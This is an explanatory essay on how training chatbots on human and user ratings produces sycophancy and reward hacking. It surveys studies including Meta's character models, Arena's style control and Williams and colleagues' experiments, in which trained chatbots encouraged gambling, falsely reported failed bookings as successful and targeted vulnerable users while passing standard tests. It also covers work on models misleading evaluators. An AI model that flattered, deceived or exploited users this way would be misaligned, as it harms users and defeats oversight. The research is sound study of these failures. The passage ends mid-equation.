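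OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and rewarding lower scores. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

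These are large improvements, but the A/B figures are relative, so they don't show how common sycophantic answers still are. If the tests used the same scoring method as the training, part of the gain may come from answers that score better without being noticeably less sycophantic.

Outside research supports the claim that later models behave better, at least in conversations with vulnerable people. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises two studies. Researchers from institutions including City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. The models differ in many other ways besides how OpenAI uses ratings, so neither study isolates the effect of that change.

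A second group at Meta has become more cautious about relying on users' reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including thumbs ratings and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but judged the classifiers unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

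Nie and colleagues' reasons come from how people use the rating buttons. Users tend not to press thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, but they do when it later gives a concrete answer, so a classifier trained on thumbs scores long answers above useful questions. Many thumbs come at the end of a conversation, among thank-yous and good-nights, similar to the pattern that Han and colleagues found with hearts. Approval rates also vary between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a classifier can do well by recognising the activity without measuring the quality of the reply. Nie and colleagues report these as observations and give no figures for the size of the effects.

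The main reward for Meta's chatbot characters comes from paid raters, who compare replies and choose the more engaging one. Users' reactions have a smaller role, helping to rank candidate replies when the developers select examples for the model to imitate. Meta released eight versions trained this way to the public, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in usage per user.

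Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testing, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited the reward model's errors. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

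Meta got cleaner data and more control over it by moving from users to paid raters, but the goal was still engagement. Hiring raters doesn't make the system more truthful if they are asked to pick the more engaging reply.

Nie and colleagues also found that emoji use increased for a reason other than the ratings. They removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers think the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation and that training amplified the copying. A change that appears after training on ratings may therefore have another cause, which is one more reason for caution about the GPT-4o update.

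### Weighting ratings against other rewards

Meta and OpenAI used the same main safeguard, making users' ratings one of several rewards. In the simplest arrangement, developers multiply each reward by a weight and add the results.

Suppose a user types something unclear, and the model can either ask what they meant or say a warm goodbye. As invented scores, let the question get 1.5 for helpfulness and 1 for hearts, and the goodbye 1.2 and 2. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and w on hearts, the totals are

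question: 0.7 × 1.5 + w × 1 = 1.05 + w

goodbye: 0.7 × 1.2 + w × 2 = 0.84 + 2w

The goodbye scores higher once w, the weight on hearts, is above 0.21. The model therefore learns to ask the question when w is 0.1 and to say goodbye when w is 0.3, although the weight on helpfulness is the same in both cases. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update follows this pattern. The company could have left its main reward unchanged and still weakened that reward's influence by adding others that favoured agreeable answers.

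Helpfulness had even less influence on the goodbyes in Meta's actual training, because each reward model had its own set of prompts and the helpfulness model didn't score the answers used to train the chatbot to get hearts. Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weights with a constraint, so that a heart counts only if the answer is also helpful enough. In the example, a minimum helpfulness of 1.4 would rule out the goodbye whatever the weights. They haven't tested this, and it would protect accuracy only as far as the helpfulness raters could recognise a false answer.

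Han and colleagues consider a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. By their figures, it brought 97 extra hearts per million messages, but the low end of the margin of error is close to zero, even before allowing for users who give several hearts. Helpfulness fell slightly, safety violations rose by 1.4 points and the share of messages containing "bye" almost tripled. Hearts may understate the benefit, since everyone sees the warmer tone but hardly anyone presses the button. Still, without figures on retention or on what users thought of the answers, the case for training on hearts is weak even at the lower weight. It is weaker still for factual questions, where the classifier was of little use.

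OpenAI's reward against sycophancy seems to have achieved more, but some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but The Decoder reports that the backlash led the company to restore the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, officially because fewer people were using it. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other serious harm among ChatGPT users. The lawsuits don't establish that the chatbot caused the harm, but according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes was difficult to contain.

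The commercial pressure to please users continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

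## What raters reward besides a good answer

Raters tend to prefer answers that are longer, more neatly formatted, more confident or more agreeable, whether or not those answers are better. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was an extreme case. Many raters share these tastes, so collecting more ratings doesn't average them out. Some of the effects are small and fairly easy to correct, but others are large and have no tested remedy.

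### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often better because they can explain more, so the difficulty is telling useful length from padding. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive, and then fell.

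Arena, the public voting site formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has published estimates of how much voters reward things besides a good answer. Visitors vote for one of two answers or declare a tie, and they learn the models' names only after voting. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and ranks the chatbots by the resulting scores.

In August 2024 the site's researchers described a correction called style control in a blog post titled *Does style matter?* They added the style of the two answers to the formula:

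P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(gap between the models' scores + style effect))]

The style effect is the sum of A's leads over B in each feature, each multiplied by that feature's coefficient. The fit estimates the coefficients and the models' scores together, so a model no longer gets credit for votes that its style explains.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
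| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If two models are otherwise equal, an answer that is one unit longer on the researchers' normalised scale has a 56% chance of winning. An answer that scores one unit higher for lists has a 53% chance if length is left out of the fit, but less than 51% once it is included. Most of the apparent preference for formatting therefore seems to come from formatted answers being longer.

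With style control, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made style control the default in 2025.

A developer could make the same correction when fitting a reward model. In the Suez example, the long answer with the wrong date scores 0.405 above the short answer with the right one. If the wrong answer were two units longer, Arena's coefficient would subtract 0.498 from its score for length, and the correct answer would score 0.09 higher. That would fix the ranking without anyone checking the date. But the correction would also subtract 0.498 from an equally long answer whose extra detail was accurate and useful, and it would do nothing if the two answers were the same length.

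### Llama 4 and private testing

Style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had taken second place on Arena. This version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, and Meta had not released it to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. The version that Meta had released came 32nd when Arena tested it.

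With style control, the experimental version ranked fifth instead of second. If the two versions were about equally capable, correcting for length and formatting removed only a small part of the experimental version's advantage. The rest may have come from its tone, which style control doesn't measure. The experimental version may also have been better in other ways, and we can't rule this out because Meta didn't publish a full account of how the two differed.

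*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, argued that the problem went beyond one model. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received about 30% between them. Companies with more data can learn more about what Arena's voters like. Cohere has models on the site, so it had an interest in the outcome.

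Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points above that version's true level on average.

Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any company could test several versions, and that Arena published scores only for released models. Collecting new votes after a release would remove the 10 points gained by luck, but not any advantage gained by choosing the version whose manner voters liked best, because the new voters would probably have the same tastes.

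### Confident tone

Overconfidence is harder to correct than length because it makes errors harder for raters to notice. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simpler language, or in more complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

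| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones, but the researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

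The researchers checked only about 50 or 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are rough, and they concede that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for the small sample to explain.

Overall quality scores from a separate group of workers had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. Sounding confident may have raised the scores, or better answers may have seemed more confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere whose answers received similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differed in other ways.

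Workers' general impressions of an answer also affected how they judged particular errors. In the first experiment, some answers were paired with the wrong question. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the mismatch did not make them any less true.

Better instructions are the easiest remedy, but telling workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google didn't prevent these mistakes. Workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair and can't have looked up much. Asking them to go through a list of errors before giving an overall score made their scores more consistent with the errors they had marked, but that doesn't help with errors they missed.

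Expert raters with enough time should do better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends expert labels and fact-checking when raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Hosking and colleagues also suggest trained raters but didn't test any. They used their own checks as the standard of accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap hired experts would close.

### Agreement with the user

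In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether crowd workers preferred answers that agreed with the user, using comparisons the workers had made for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and fitted a regression to predict the workers' choices from these features.

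No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model, so the 23 features capture most of what that reward model had learned.

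Sharma and colleagues tested whether the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 favored agreement over truth. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, then generated persuasive answers that agreed with the user, choosing each from 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the persuasive answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Detail may account for some of that preference, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

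Crowd workers also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and were judging somebody else's misconception. A user who believed the misconception would presumably be harder to convince.

Sharma and colleagues also tried a simple correction, inserting a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. This reduced sycophancy only somewhat. They compared the results with an ideal reward model that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, each reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal one, which had no truthful answer to pick in those cases.

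### When agreement is appropriate

Counting how often raters prefer agreement overstates the problem, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), separated justified from unjustified agreement by using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to grade each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

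They applied it to three collections of ratings: Anthropic's comparisons, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, which gathers choices from people in five countries. The last column of the table below leaves out pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable.

| Ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
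| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is harmless. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in all three collections, by 14 points in the Anthropic and Arena data and 4 in Community Alignment.

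Arena's voters also favoured agreement with moral or personal claims that the grader considered invalid. The margin in favour of the more agreeable answer on these claims was 23.4 points on Arena, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. On Arena, the preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, whereas in the Anthropic data it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

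Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the role given to raters may explain part of the difference. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowd workers were asked to choose as if they had written the request. People may be more willing to see a claim corrected when it isn't theirs. But the collections also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' role. The analysis also didn't adjust for length or other qualities that may correlate with agreement.

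The Meta researchers recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting. They didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so we don't know how much this would help. Ratings are only one source of sycophancy. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

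### Advice about personal conflicts

People have most reason to want agreement when the question is about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often chatbots give this agreement and how people respond to it.

The researchers first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, answered that the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases on average. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted reader explained that visitors were supposed to take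 their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that the person had not been wrong, and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, including lying about when a document was sent and copying a supervisor's signature. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, they affirmed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did.

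Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either disapproving or about as sycophantic as commercial models. The table shows how much the approving version changed participants' answers on scales from 1 to 7.

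| | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the approving replies more and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

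The quality ratings matter most for training, because a developer would collect them. The extra 0.46 points in the live chats is a moderate effect. Its margin of error suggests that a random person in the group given approving replies would have rated them higher than a random person in the other group rated theirs about 59% of the time. A reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to favour approval, and the ratings would not show that the advice had made people less willing to apologise.

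Warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like ones had about the same effect on participants' judgement of themselves. In the second study, participants rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but replies labelled as AI-written influenced them just as much.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. All the participants were in the United States. The experiments measured what people said they would do. The verdicts on the Reddit posts reflect that forum's norms, although the researchers got similar results when they used crowd workers' judgements instead.

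One possible correction is to have someone other than the user rate advice about personal conflicts. The Reddit readers had nothing to gain from approving of the writer, and they disapproved in every case the study used. But outside raters hear only one side of the story and don't know what happened afterwards. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers also take long-term outcomes into account.

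### Ratings without a stable preference

Correcting ratings for length, tone or agreement assumes that the ratings also reflect a real judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by finding cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, a collection of scores for chatbot answers. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

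They then looked closely at 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the same person had rated an identical question and answer more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person saw the chatbot reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference. In another 14, they thought people had formed a judgement on the spot from whatever they happened to notice. For example, someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

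Wording also affected the ratings. In a second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency wasn't purely random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests.

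In their summary of the paper, they also say that this filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but in the detailed results that figure is the difference between the two halves. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half as much, or about 6.6 points.

The new verdicts may not be better. Someone who gives every request a harm rating of 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who rate most requests near the top of the scale can't contradict themselves as much. That could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Filtering might then favour strict raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering improves the reward model.

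Companies also can't fix inconsistent ratings by hiring a particular kind of person, because raters' age, politics, psychology and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The researchers suggest having raters score a few items more than once, which would at least show a developer how stable the ratings are. If many people give the same greeting a 10 one time and a 100 another, their scores for greetings should carry little weight.

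### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgement can also change over the course of a job. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined records of crowd workers who each labelled 200 photographs. Accuracy was 94.9% overall, but one worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. The researchers chose this worker as a clear example, so this doesn't show how common such declines are. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the emotional tone of texts. They increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, a possible sign of inattention, and their agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two of them did this most.

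Neither study involved choosing between chatbot answers. Tired raters might make more random mistakes, or they might rely more on length and confidence because these are easy to see. The second would be worse, because collecting more ratings wouldn't cancel it out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Chatbots trained on these ratings would be slow to suggest practical help or question what the user said.

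They calculate how a small shift in raters' choices could affect training. Suppose raters are stressed during 20% of comparisons, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. That answer's overall win rate rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If it would otherwise have won half the time, it now wins 53%, and its score rises by ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47) = 0.12 relative to the other answer's. The best policy's odds of giving the comforting answer then rise by 13% with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, and become 3.3 times as high with β = 0.1.

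Ratings from people who work for the same supplier on similar material may also shift together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average rating would be only as precise as one from about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift of 3 points harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from people who rate chatbot answers, and most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts. The paper therefore gives reasons to look for the effect but doesn't show that it exists.

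The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, some about grief, loneliness or crises and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how much each answer validates the user. The first trial would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model, to test whether the measurements are reliable and can detect differences between the stages. It couldn't show that stressed raters caused any difference, because the stages also differ in their data and training methods.

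A direct test would need company records of what each rater saw and chose over time, or an experiment comparing raters under different working conditions. A company that has stored who made each rating and when could start by checking whether raters' choices change between the start and end of a shift.

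## When a model can raise its rating without improving the answer

A model can exploit raters' fixed preference for long or confident answers without changing anyone's mind. Meta's chatbot, for example, said goodbye more often because people tend to react with a heart when they end a conversation. But a rating also depends on what the rater believes and feels at the time, and an answer can change both. If misleading or flattering people earns higher ratings, training makes a model do it more often.

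In the Suez example, 60% of raters prefer answer A, which wrongly gives 1859 as the opening date, to the correct answer B. Suppose another version of A falsely adds that people often confuse the opening with a celebration held in 1869. This makes raters who half-remember 1869 doubt themselves, and 80% prefer the new version to B. Its score lead over B is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, compared with 0.405 for the original A. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, training makes the original A 2.25 times as likely as B and the new version 16 times as likely. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model only has to write such a sentence occasionally by chance for training to make it more common.

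### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' reactions would produce this kind of behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, and simulated the users with language models. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

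| Setting | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
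| Politics | A view on a contested issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's opinion |

Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the chatbot replied to a batch of them and the simulated users scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the chatbot with KTO, which can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

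Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit who was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more cards. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained this way.

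### Targeting a small minority

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which Williams and colleagues thought unrealistic for therapy. They then divided the therapy users into two groups. The vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. The other users were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while advising everyone else appropriately.

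Such a small minority can have this effect because the chatbot can distinguish its members from other users. Suppose encouraging a bad habit raises a vulnerable user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points (0.02 − 0.98), so training would discourage it. Encouraging only vulnerable users would raise each of their ratings by 1 point and leave the other ratings unchanged.

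The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users when the profiles didn't mention gullibility and the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another test, the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

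Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. A tester would have had to pose as one of the vulnerable users to find the problem.

The researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, in case this led it to notice the harm, but it almost never did. The reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's reply.

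### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the published tests, so those tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

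The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a list of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini let many of these replies through, even though it was shown that the booking had failed and its instructions defined hiding errors from the user as deception.

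In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful, apparently by learning from the borderline ones that remained. An AI judge is in effect another rater, and training can exploit its mistakes too. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the experiment can't show how many.

### How realistic the simulated users were

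Some of the experiment's conditions were artificial. The booking tool kept failing, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit users who reward bad behaviour, but it does not show how many real users would reward it.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. The 2% result means only a small minority of real users would have to give such ratings. They think these ratings would come from users who want validation, rate before the consequences are clear, or can't see what the chatbot did. A few users might reward harmful replies on purpose. Repeating the experiment with real people would have been very expensive and, in conversations about drugs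 or violence, hard to justify ethically.

The simulation also supplied many more ratings than a company would get. It treated an eighth of conversations as rated, while Chai's users rated about 1% of replies. If 2% of users are vulnerable and people rate 1% of conversations, only one conversation in 5,000 produces a rating from a vulnerable user. But ten million conversations would produce 2,000 of these ratings, or 2% of the total, the same share as in the experiment. This assumes that vulnerable users are as likely to rate as anyone else.

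Williams and colleagues cited a study of human evaluators, published at about the same time, as evidence that real people can be misled. Carroll, co-lead author on the simulation paper, later helped write a critique of that study.

### Misleading human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) argued that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. The paper tested this on a reading task, in which the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and a programming task, in which it had to write a program to solve a given problem.

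The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and one fitted to votes from Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who checked programs mostly wrote a few simple tests. The researchers then hired 35 readers and 10 student programmers to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten minutes per program.

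| | Reading (verdicts on arguments) | Reading (Arena votes) | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers the evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. When a model had been trained with the first reward model, readers did worse than chance, although they used their full three minutes. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

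### The dispute over the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this study but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

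They then gave the full passage to both the trained model and the reward model based on Arena votes. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they used the newer Llama 3.1, and they also told it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

To separate the effects of these changes, the critics kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the only reason for the original reward hacking. The critics' summary overstates this result by attributing the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text.

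Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, the training with the other reading reward model, or the programming experiment. The original code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. They suspect the length limit encouraged dense code that people found hard to check.

The original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long passage, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates realistic supervision. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also said they had never instructed the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. The critics consider the missing passage a serious bug and point out that the paper didn't mention it.

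Nobody disputes that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reading experiments show what happens when a model can't see the evidence and its reward model can't check the answer, so they are weak evidence about RLHF in general. A careful developer could avoid this problem by supplying the whole passage. It is harder to avoid with the Suez question, where a rater who doesn't know the date has no passage to consult. The critique affects the programming result less, but that experiment needs to be corrected and rerun. Both sides accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and the critics think that training on users' reactions has already had this effect in real products.

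### Raters who see only part of what happened

In 2024 Lang, Emmons and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of raters who can't see everything a model does. In their theory, a rater's score is the average value of the outcomes that fit what the rater saw, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

Suppose an assistant books hotel rooms, and half of its attempts fail. A successful booking is worth 1 to the user. A failure is worth 0 if the assistant admits it and −2 if it doesn't, because the user will arrive to find there is no room. The user sees only the assistant's message. When it reports a successful booking, she is 90% sure that this is true and rates the message

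0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

She gives an admitted failure 0.

| | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Admits failures | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Always reports success | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The dishonest assistant gets twice the rating of the honest one, and more ratings from users with the same beliefs would only confirm its lead. If users learned that half of its bookings were false, they would rate its messages at −0.5, and lying would no longer raise its rating.

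The theory's term for this is deceptive inflation, which means making results look better than they are. A second fault is overjustification, in which a model impresses the rater by doing something that makes the true outcome worse. Suppose the assistant sends a long proof after each successful booking. Having to read it lowers the true value of the booking from 1 to 0.9, but it makes the user certain that she has a room, so her rating rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Lang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if the policy with the highest ratings isn't the best policy, it must have at least one of these two faults.

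### Modelling what raters believe

A developer who knows what raters believe can try to work out the values behind their ratings. If s is the value of a successful booking and f is the value of a hidden failure, the user's rating gives

0.9 × s + 0.1 × f = 0.7

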